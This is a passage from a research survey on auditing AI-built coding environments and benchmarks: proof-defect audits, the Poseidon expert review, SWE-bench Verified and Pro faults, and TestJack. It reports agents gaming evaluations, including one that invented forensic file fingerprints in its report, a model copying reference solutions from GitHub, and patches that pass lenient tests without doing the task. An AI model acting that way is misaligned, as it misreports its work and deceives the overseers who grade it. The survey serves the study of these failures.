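The wrong implementations were also difficult cases, since they had been submitted as finished. For nearly every model, the most common mistake in the programming runs was breaking something the request had not mentioned. A reviewer that compares the code with the request can easily miss such a mistake.

### Planted defects in proved programs

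GPT-5.6 Sol, which accepted more than half of the wrong code above, made no wrong judgements in a smaller test reported in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The test used 12 short Python functions, each packaged with a formal specification and a proof that the function meets it. The researchers prepared a clean and a defective version of each package. A proof checker accepted all 24 versions because the defects were in what the proofs set out to prove, and the proofs themselves were valid.

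There were three defects of each of four kinds:

- The specification demanded too little of the result.
- A proof relied on a shortcut that nobody had justified.
- The proof described a different program from the one in the package.
- The formal rules for the programming language were wrong.

In one package, for example, an added rule skipped the function's incorrect code and supplied the required result. The proof was valid under that rule, but the function did not work.

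The researchers fixed the packages, labels, auditor's instructions and analysis before the audits began. Each audit ran in a new session with one read-only package. The auditor had no access to the paired version, earlier reviews or the builder's account of its work.

In the 24 planned audits, the auditor detected 10 of the 12 defects and accepted all 12 clean packages. The other two audits stopped without a verdict because the model provider lacked capacity. When each was retried once, the auditor detected both remaining defects. Zhai and colleagues keep 10 out of 12 as the main result because their protocol counted a missing verdict as a failure. An acceptance gate that requires an explicit pass would also have kept those two packages out.

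Twelve cases leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for 12 out of 12 runs from 75.8% to 100%, so the true miss rate could be nearly a quarter, and so could the true false rejection rate. To measure a miss rate of about 20% to within five points, a study would need roughly

1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246

defective items.

The labels are also not fully independent, because the research team planted the defects and one of its experts checked the labels. The expert already knew which version was supposed to be defective and spent about five minutes on each pair. The team chose tasks whose scope was easy to inspect.

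Several things could explain why the two results for GPT-5.6 Sol differ. The functions were short, the defects were artificial, and the instructions told the auditor to compare the proof with the program and look for unjustified rules. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers faced real mistakes in whole projects. Error rates therefore depend on the instructions and material as well as the model, and a team cannot apply rates from one kind of audit to another.

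Zhai and colleagues also describe a less artificial case in which an audit missed a gap. An agent wrote and proved a specification for a function that transfers tokens in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The proof checker, an auditor and a separate model acting as judge all passed it, but a later comparison with the reference showed that the specification covered only transfers that begin with an empty event log.

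### What a wrong verdict costs

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on what happens after it. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, models failed a request 9 to 19 points more often when they built on a state with unnoticed mistakes than when they attempted the same request on the developers' code.

False rejections did much less harm, because the agent kept its work and only had to look at it again. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 100 series of requests. They sent the agent a rejection message when a submission failed the hidden tests, and also after some correct submissions chosen at random. When an agent changed correct work after a false rejection, the work stayed correct about 98% of the time. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the share of completed series by at most two percentage points. Rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit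 of the accurate messages, but the agents still did no worse than with no messages at all.

This may help explain why separate review improved results in the comparison of 17 checking designs, even though the reviewers here did so badly. An agent can test an objection and ignore it if it is wrong, while a justified objection may lead to a repair. Even a poor judge can therefore be useful as a source of suggestions, but it would do more damage in a pipeline that discards whatever it rejects.

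More detailed findings also help. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their mistakes after one message saying only that the work had failed, and 54% to 59% after up to eight rounds of such messages. Telling them once which tests had failed led to about as many repairs as three of those rounds. An audit report that identifies a reproducible fault can therefore reduce the number of audit rounds, if the fault is real.

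### An expert audit of accepted environments

The studies above tested auditors on code and proofs. In *Poseidon* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts checked environments that an automatic verifier had accepted. The pipeline turns scientific code into tasks such as reproducing an analysis or correcting an error in it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes each task and GPT-5.5 audits it. One audit criterion, missing from Gym-Anything's checklists, is that the grader must accept the reference answer and reject representative wrong ones.

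Zhang and colleagues drew a random sample of 600 from the collection's 97,659 accepted environments, stratified by scientific field, task type and difficulty. Three experts, at least one from the relevant field, examined each environment without seeing the verifier's decision, scores or explanations. They recorded their own judgements before discussing any disagreements, and a senior auditor settled those that remained.

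The experts checked whether the task made scientific sense, whether its instruction determined a valid answer, and whether the reference program did what the instruction described. A separate procedure ran the program twice and gave the grader at least two wrong answers. An environment counted as valid only if it met every criterion.

Of the 600 environments, 573 (95.5%) passed. The other 27 failed at least one criterion or could not be verified, and the paper does not give separate counts. If the sample is representative, a 95% interval for the share that did not pass is about 3.1% to 6.5%, or 3,000 to 6,300 environments in the whole collection.

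This is much better evidence about accepted environments than Gym-Anything provides, and it is more direct than RSI-Forge's quality ratings from single experts. But it does not measure either of the verifier's error rates. The 4.5% corresponds to the 12.9% in the worked example, which is the share of accepted environments that are defective, not to the 20% of defective environments that the auditor misses.

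Suppose that a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of sound environments and that 4.5% of the environments it accepts are defective. If 40% of the candidates were defective, it would have missed about 6% of the defective ones, but if only 5% were defective, it would have missed about 81%. The accepted environments would have the same defect rate in both cases, but the second verifier would let through many more defective environments if the creation agent were less careful.

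The experts examined no rejected environments, so the false rejection rate is unknown. Including some would also have made the blinding more effective, because an expert who knew how the researchers had drawn the sample could infer that every environment in it had passed.

The paper does not report how often the three experts agreed before their discussion. Its rule for passing also differs between the main text, which requires approval from all three experts, and the appendix, which lets discussion or the senior auditor resolve a disagreement. An environment that one expert initially failed might count as valid only under the appendix's rule.

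Repairs add a further complication. The verifier returns its findings to the creation agent for up to three rounds, and 49.4% of the environments it rejected in the first round later passed. Many were presumably repaired, but resubmission also gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. If it misses 20% of defects each time, independently, an environment that it has rejected once and that nobody has really repaired has a chance of

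1 − 0.8² = 0.36

of passing one of the next two audits. Requiring two passes reduces false acceptances, whereas allowing repeated attempts at one pass increases them. Separate expert results for the recovered environments would show whether they contain more defects than those that passed at once.

### Why the grader's agreement figures do not apply to the audits

Gym-Anything reports validation figures for its grader but not for its audit agent. Aggarwal and colleagues compared three grading methods with human judgements on 60 randomly chosen attempts by Gemini 3 Flash.

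| Grading method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vision-language model with a checklist for the task | 93.3% |
| Vision-language model giving one overall judgement | 81.7% |
| Script written by a model | 43.3% |

The checklist grader disagreed with people on four attempts and the single-judgement grader on 11. Agreement on individual checklist items was 90.9%. The scripts did badly mainly because they could not read the format of the solver's files, so the result is weak evidence about scripts that a person has written and tested.

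Agreement combines false passes and false failures in one number, and it can be high even for a poor grader when one outcome is common. Gemini 3 Flash fully passed 22.6% of the tasks in the main test set. If human graders passed a similar share of the 60 attempts, a grader that failed every attempt would agree with them about 77% of the time.

A second checklist looks for shortcuts, such as editing a data file directly when the task calls for using the program. Across about 3,000 attempts, it raised 21 flags on high-scoring ones, and 15 of those flags were correct. In one correct case, an agent using Autopsy, a program for forensic analysis, invented the file fingerprints in its report instead of copying those on the screen. Any flag reduces an attempt's score to zero, including the six that were wrong.

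Of the 21 flags, 15 were correct, which indicates how far to trust a flag but not how many shortcuts the checklist missed. The 21 flags were about 1.5% of the high-scoring attempts, so there were roughly 1,400 such attempts. If just 1% of the unflagged attempts also involved a shortcut, the checklist would have missed about 14 shortcuts and caught only about half of the total.

An environment auditor has a harder job than this grader because it has to judge whether the environment and its expected answers are right. The grader is given expected answers, taken from the setup files or found online, and compares the attempt with them. In the expenses task, a grader could agree with people every time about whether cell B2 contains the expected 4,310, even if the correct total is 3,875.

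The auditor also often works from screenshots that the creation agent selected, whereas the grader sees the recorded attempt. The grader checks for specific results, such as whether a report contains a certain section, while the auditor also has to judge broader questions, such as whether data is challenging enough. The 93.3% agreement rate on specific results therefore can't be used to estimate the error rate on the broader questions.

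## SWE-bench Verified: defects that survived a checklist review

Human reviewers also pass defective tasks. SWE-bench Verified, one of the two benchmarks in the comparison of 17 checking designs, is a well-documented case. Each of its tasks comes from a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 Python projects on GitHub. The solver receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch.

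The grader then runs two groups of tests that the solver never sees, and a patch must pass both. The tests in the first group come from the developers' fix and fail without it. Those in the second group pass with or without the fix and check whether the patch has broken anything else.

### The review of 2024

The original SWE-bench included tasks that were hard or impossible to solve for reasons unrelated to skill. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers experienced in Python screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. The developers were not necessarily experts in the benchmark's 12 projects, but they had time to study the code. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks and used them to test each prospective reviewer.

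Three reviewers labelled each task separately. They answered two main questions:

- Is the issue description so vague that the task is unfair?
- Do the tests from the original fix reject valid solutions?

Reviewers answered on a scale from 0 to 3. A 0 or 1 meant a minor problem at most, and a 2 or 3 meant that OpenAI should discard the task. They also estimated how long a developer would need to complete the task and could report other major problems, such as tests that are easy to game.

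OpenAI gave each task the most severe of its three reviewers' labels, so one reviewer could exclude a task. It accepted that this rule would also remove sound tasks. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems, leaving about 539. To reach 500, it kept as many as possible of those that would take more than an hour and chose the rest at random.

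Even this strict rule could let many faulty tasks through, because so many of the original tasks were faulty. Suppose 1,100 of the 1,699 tasks had unfair tests and each reviewer independently missed 40% of them. All three reviewers would miss 0.4³ = 6.4%, or about 70 tasks, which is 13% of the 539 that remained. If the reviewers tended to miss the same tasks, the share would be higher.

### The audit of February 2026

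Eighteen months later, the best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

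| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require implementation details that the issue doesn't specify | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check additional features that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task from the second row, the original fix addressed three separate issues in a mathematical function, but the task description covered only one. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.

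OpenAI says that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. Elsewhere it says that the same 59.4% have problems with the tests, the description or both. The first two rows, which clearly concern unfair tests, account for about 75 of the 82 tasks.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 often failed them. Even if the other 362 tasks have no faults, at least 82 of the 500 (16.4%) are defective. The true number is probably higher, because a model can consistently pass an unfair test if it happens to make the same choices as the original developers.

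### A test that requires an unstated name

The task pylint-4551 shows how a correct solution can fail. Pylint checks Python code and includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. In the issue, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The user's example is a class with a parameter written as `a: str = None`, which the user wants the diagram to show as `a : String`.

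The developers' fix included a new helper function named `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by that name. The issue never mentions the name. Suppose that a solver makes pyreverse read type hints correctly but puts the new code inside an existing function. The grading then goes as follows:

1. The grader adds the developers' test file to the project.
2. Python opens the file and tries to import `get_annotation`.
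3. The function doesn't exist, so Python stops with an import error.
4. None of the tests in that file runs, and the solver fails the task.

The solver fails before any test in the file checks how pyreverse handles type hints. In the expenses task, an equivalent grader would accept the March total only if the solver had named the cell MarchTravelTotal, which the instruction doesn't ask for.

Gym-Anything's checklist had no item on leaked answers, but OpenAI's reviewers were asked about this kind of fault. All three must have rated it 0 or 1, or the task would not have been accepted. OpenAI doesn't explain why they gave those ratings. To notice the fault, a reviewer has to think of a valid solution that the test would reject, and the import looks unremarkable to someone who knows the original fix.

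### Why capable solvers exposed the fault

A capable model can find an alternative solution that the reviewers didn't think of. If its patch handles type hints correctly but fails with an import error, the fault in the test is easy to see.

By 2026, a strong model's failure was a much better reason to suspect the task than a weaker model's failure had been when the benchmark appeared. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the benchmark then and left 334 tasks unsolved. Even if all 82 faulty tasks were among them, they would account for only 25% of its failures. For a model that solves 80.9% and leaves about 96 tasks unsolved, they could account for up to 86%.

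More recent models can find many of these faults without seeing a solver's attempt. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026; not the Aggarwal who wrote Gym-Anything) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol only the task description and the tests. Each model had to list what the tests require and mark each requirement as stated, settled by convention or left open. For every open requirement, it also had to describe a reasonable fix that would fail or explain why none would. A task counted as unfair only if both models judged it so.

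The pair flagged 89% of 112 tasks that earlier human audits had found unfair and 4% of 94 that appeared sound. These 206 tasks were clear cases, so accuracy on borderline tasks could be lower. Across all of SWE-bench Verified, the pair flagged 117 tasks (23%).

Aggarwal and Hu then used solvers' attempts to check the flags. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the unstated requirements in the flagged tests, and 1,331 (61%) of the 2,186 patches that had failed then passed. Some of these patches may be wrong, because looser tests let more mistakes through. When the model had to loosen tests in unflagged tasks, 29% of the failed patches passed.

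### Exposure in training data

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. This is a separate fault that can arise after a task is accepted, because even a sound task loses value once a model has trained on its solution. Reviewers can't rule that out for future models by reading the task. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that exposure was likely because the tasks come from public projects.

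To test whether models had seen the tasks in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the original fix and could adapt its questions, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks this affected.

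Exposure can also hide unfair tests. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows it knew about the parameter from Django's release notes. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. An audit that examines only failed attempts could miss such tasks, because the model passes them from memory.

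### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. It withdrew the recommendation that July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two further reviews. In one, agents ran tests and studied attempts before a researcher made the final judgement, and 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) were judged broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 (34.1%) were judged broken.

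OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these results. It leaves out any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

Nobody has independently checked OpenAI's labels for all 731 tasks, but others have done their own audits of the benchmark. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* includes one person's estimate from an audit of the whole set. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) describes a revision by Reflection AI and Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark.

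| Audit | What it counted | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | Tasks that are unsolvable | 15% to 24% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks | 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests with unstated requirements | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or removed | 66% |

The 66% is much higher because it includes 223 tasks in which only the grading files changed, for example to stop a script from running unrelated tests. Excluding grading, environment and miscellaneous problems, 212 tasks (29%) had a fault in the instruction or the tests. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, but the two audits used different criteria and may have counted different tasks.

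SWE-bench Pro also let solvers find answers during an attempt. Dan and colleagues report that one model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of those tasks again once GitHub was blocked. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. This fault is in the environment, unlike exposure in training, so whoever runs the benchmark can fix it by blocking the network and deleting the history.

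### TestJack

An audit of failed attempts can find tests that are too strict, but an auditor has to look at attempts that passed to find tests that are too lenient. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with two agents.

The audit agent prepares three copies of the project: one with the solver's patch, one with the reference solution and one with neither. It divides the task description into requirements and notes which the official tests cover. It then searches the patch for code that the tests never run, shortcuts aimed at the tests, and ordinary bugs. It writes a new test for each suspected fault.

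The reviewer agent judges each new test against the task description. It rejects tests of behaviour that the task doesn't require, and it may not use the reference solution to decide what is required. TestJack overturns a pass only if it finds a test t that meets three conditions:

- t checks a requirement of the task.
- t passes on the reference solution.
- t fails on the solver's patch.

When a requirement is implied but not stated, TestJack looks at how other models handled the task. If more than half of the models that passed it mostly skip the requirement, TestJack attributes the fault to the description and lets the pass stand.

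In one SWE-bench Pro task, for example, the solver had to make Navidrome, a music server, track each album's image files. The description called for a new database column to store their locations. The solver, GPT-5.6 Sol, added the field to the program but never created the column. Its patch passed the official test, which checks only that a folder scan finds cover.jpg and doesn't involve the database. TestJack's new test set up a temporary database and looked for the column. The reference solution passed this test, and the solver's patch failed it.

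Across five benchmarks, TestJack overturned 1,545 of 4,487 passes (34.4%).

| Benchmark | Passes audited | Passes overturned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |

DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the overturned passes, so the overall figure mainly reflects that benchmark. All the attempts on the two SWE-bench sets came from GPT-5.6 Sol, while those on the other benchmarks came from several models, so the differences between rows may reflect the solvers as well as the tests.

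Yao and colleagues don't report an error rate based on human review of these verdicts. Results from a cheaper version of TestJack suggest that the verdicts can be unstable. This version audits up to three attempts per task in depth and runs the resulting tests on all the other attempts. On three benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the passes that the full audit had overturned, at 15.4% of the cost. But it overturned 1,863 passes in total, and the full audit had also overturned only 49.2% of these.

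Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to unclear task descriptions. One task requires a setting that shows whether a text display is following the newest entries, but the description doesn't define its value when automatic scrolling is off. All 30 audited attempts reported "true" and the reference solution reported "false", so every attempt failed the new test. Under the rule about implied requirements, this correctly counts as an unclear description, but the same rule could excuse a real mistake that most models make.

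The method also depends on the reference solution being correct. If that solution has the same fault as the solver's patch, TestJack discards the test that would have exposed it.

TestJack can only lower scores, because it assumes that the official tests are never too strict. OpenAI's audit found that some SWE-bench Verified tests are too strict, so an accurate score would also need an upward correction. TestJack reduces GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the benchmark from 80.5% to 74.4%. Aggarwal and Hu estimate that looser tests would add 33 to 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points, to the score of each of 30 leading submissions, and they treat these gains as upper bounds.

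### Re-auditing with solver attempts

These cases suggest that a benchmark's maintainers should audit accepted tasks again once capable solvers have attempted them, in addition to reading the tasks. For SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues first had an agent compare each task's instruction with its tests and reference solution, and a person reviewed the results. This flagged 161 tasks. They then ran four combinations of model and coding tool on every task and had a model judge whether the task was to blame for each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new, but did not flag 146 of the tasks found by reading. Of the 200 tasks flagged in total, 43 turned out to need no change.

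One task was flagged after solvers failed it. It asked them to list the applications on a Mac, using the folder name when an application's own name was unreadable. Two solvers reported "Sample.app", as instructed, but the test expected "Sample" because the original fix removed the ".app" ending. The instructions didn't mention this. After engineers added the detail, all five systems that tried the revised task solved it.

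To check such repairs, Dan and colleagues had a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference solution, write a solution from the revised instruction alone. They kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. RSI-Forge uses its reproducer similarly, but does so before accepting an environment.

Attempts seem to matter more for finding lenient tests, because a missing test is hard to notice until a wrong solution passes. Yao and colleagues also had an agent write extra tests for each task before it saw any attempt, and these caught only 13.4% of the passes that the full audit overturned. The comparison favours TestJack because it uses TestJack's own full audit as the standard.

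Auditors can also write alternative solutions themselves instead of waiting for solvers to produce them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol checked SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training. The audit counted a test as too strict only if it rejected an actual alternative fix. By this standard, 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%) had a test that was too strict, although the two models disagreed about 128 of them. A model still had to judge whether a rejected fix was reasonable.

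*Veritas* (2026) ran candidate solutions through the graders of six benchmarks and found that the graders sometimes accepted wrong solutions and, less often, rejected correct ones. In one benchmark, the graders for 27 of 82 tasks made at least one of these errors.

A task can also change after an audit without anyone editing it. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which describes the maintenance of Terminal-Bench, gives the example of tests that depend on live online services.

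### How newly built environments differ

Reviewers of SWE-bench tasks have more to rely on than auditors of a newly built environment. The software already works, and the original developers' fix passes the tests, so every task has at least one solution. The reviewers also read the tests, whereas Gym-Anything's auditors often worked from evidence that the creation agent had selected, and they could approve placeholder graders.

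The typical faults differ too. SWE-bench's unfair tests arise largely because developers wrote them to confirm one fix and the benchmark applies them to every possible fix. An agent that writes an instruction and a grader together can keep the two consistent, but it may build the same misreading into both. So the 16.4% minimum for SWE-bench Verified is not an estimate of how many defective environments a creation-audit loop would accept.

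Re-auditing a new environment is also harder. When a strong solver fails a SWE-bench task, the auditor can compare the solver's patch with a working solution. A new environment may have missing data or broken software, and there may be no working solution. TestJack could not audit such a task without a reference solution, so someone would first have to complete the task and confirm the result is correct.
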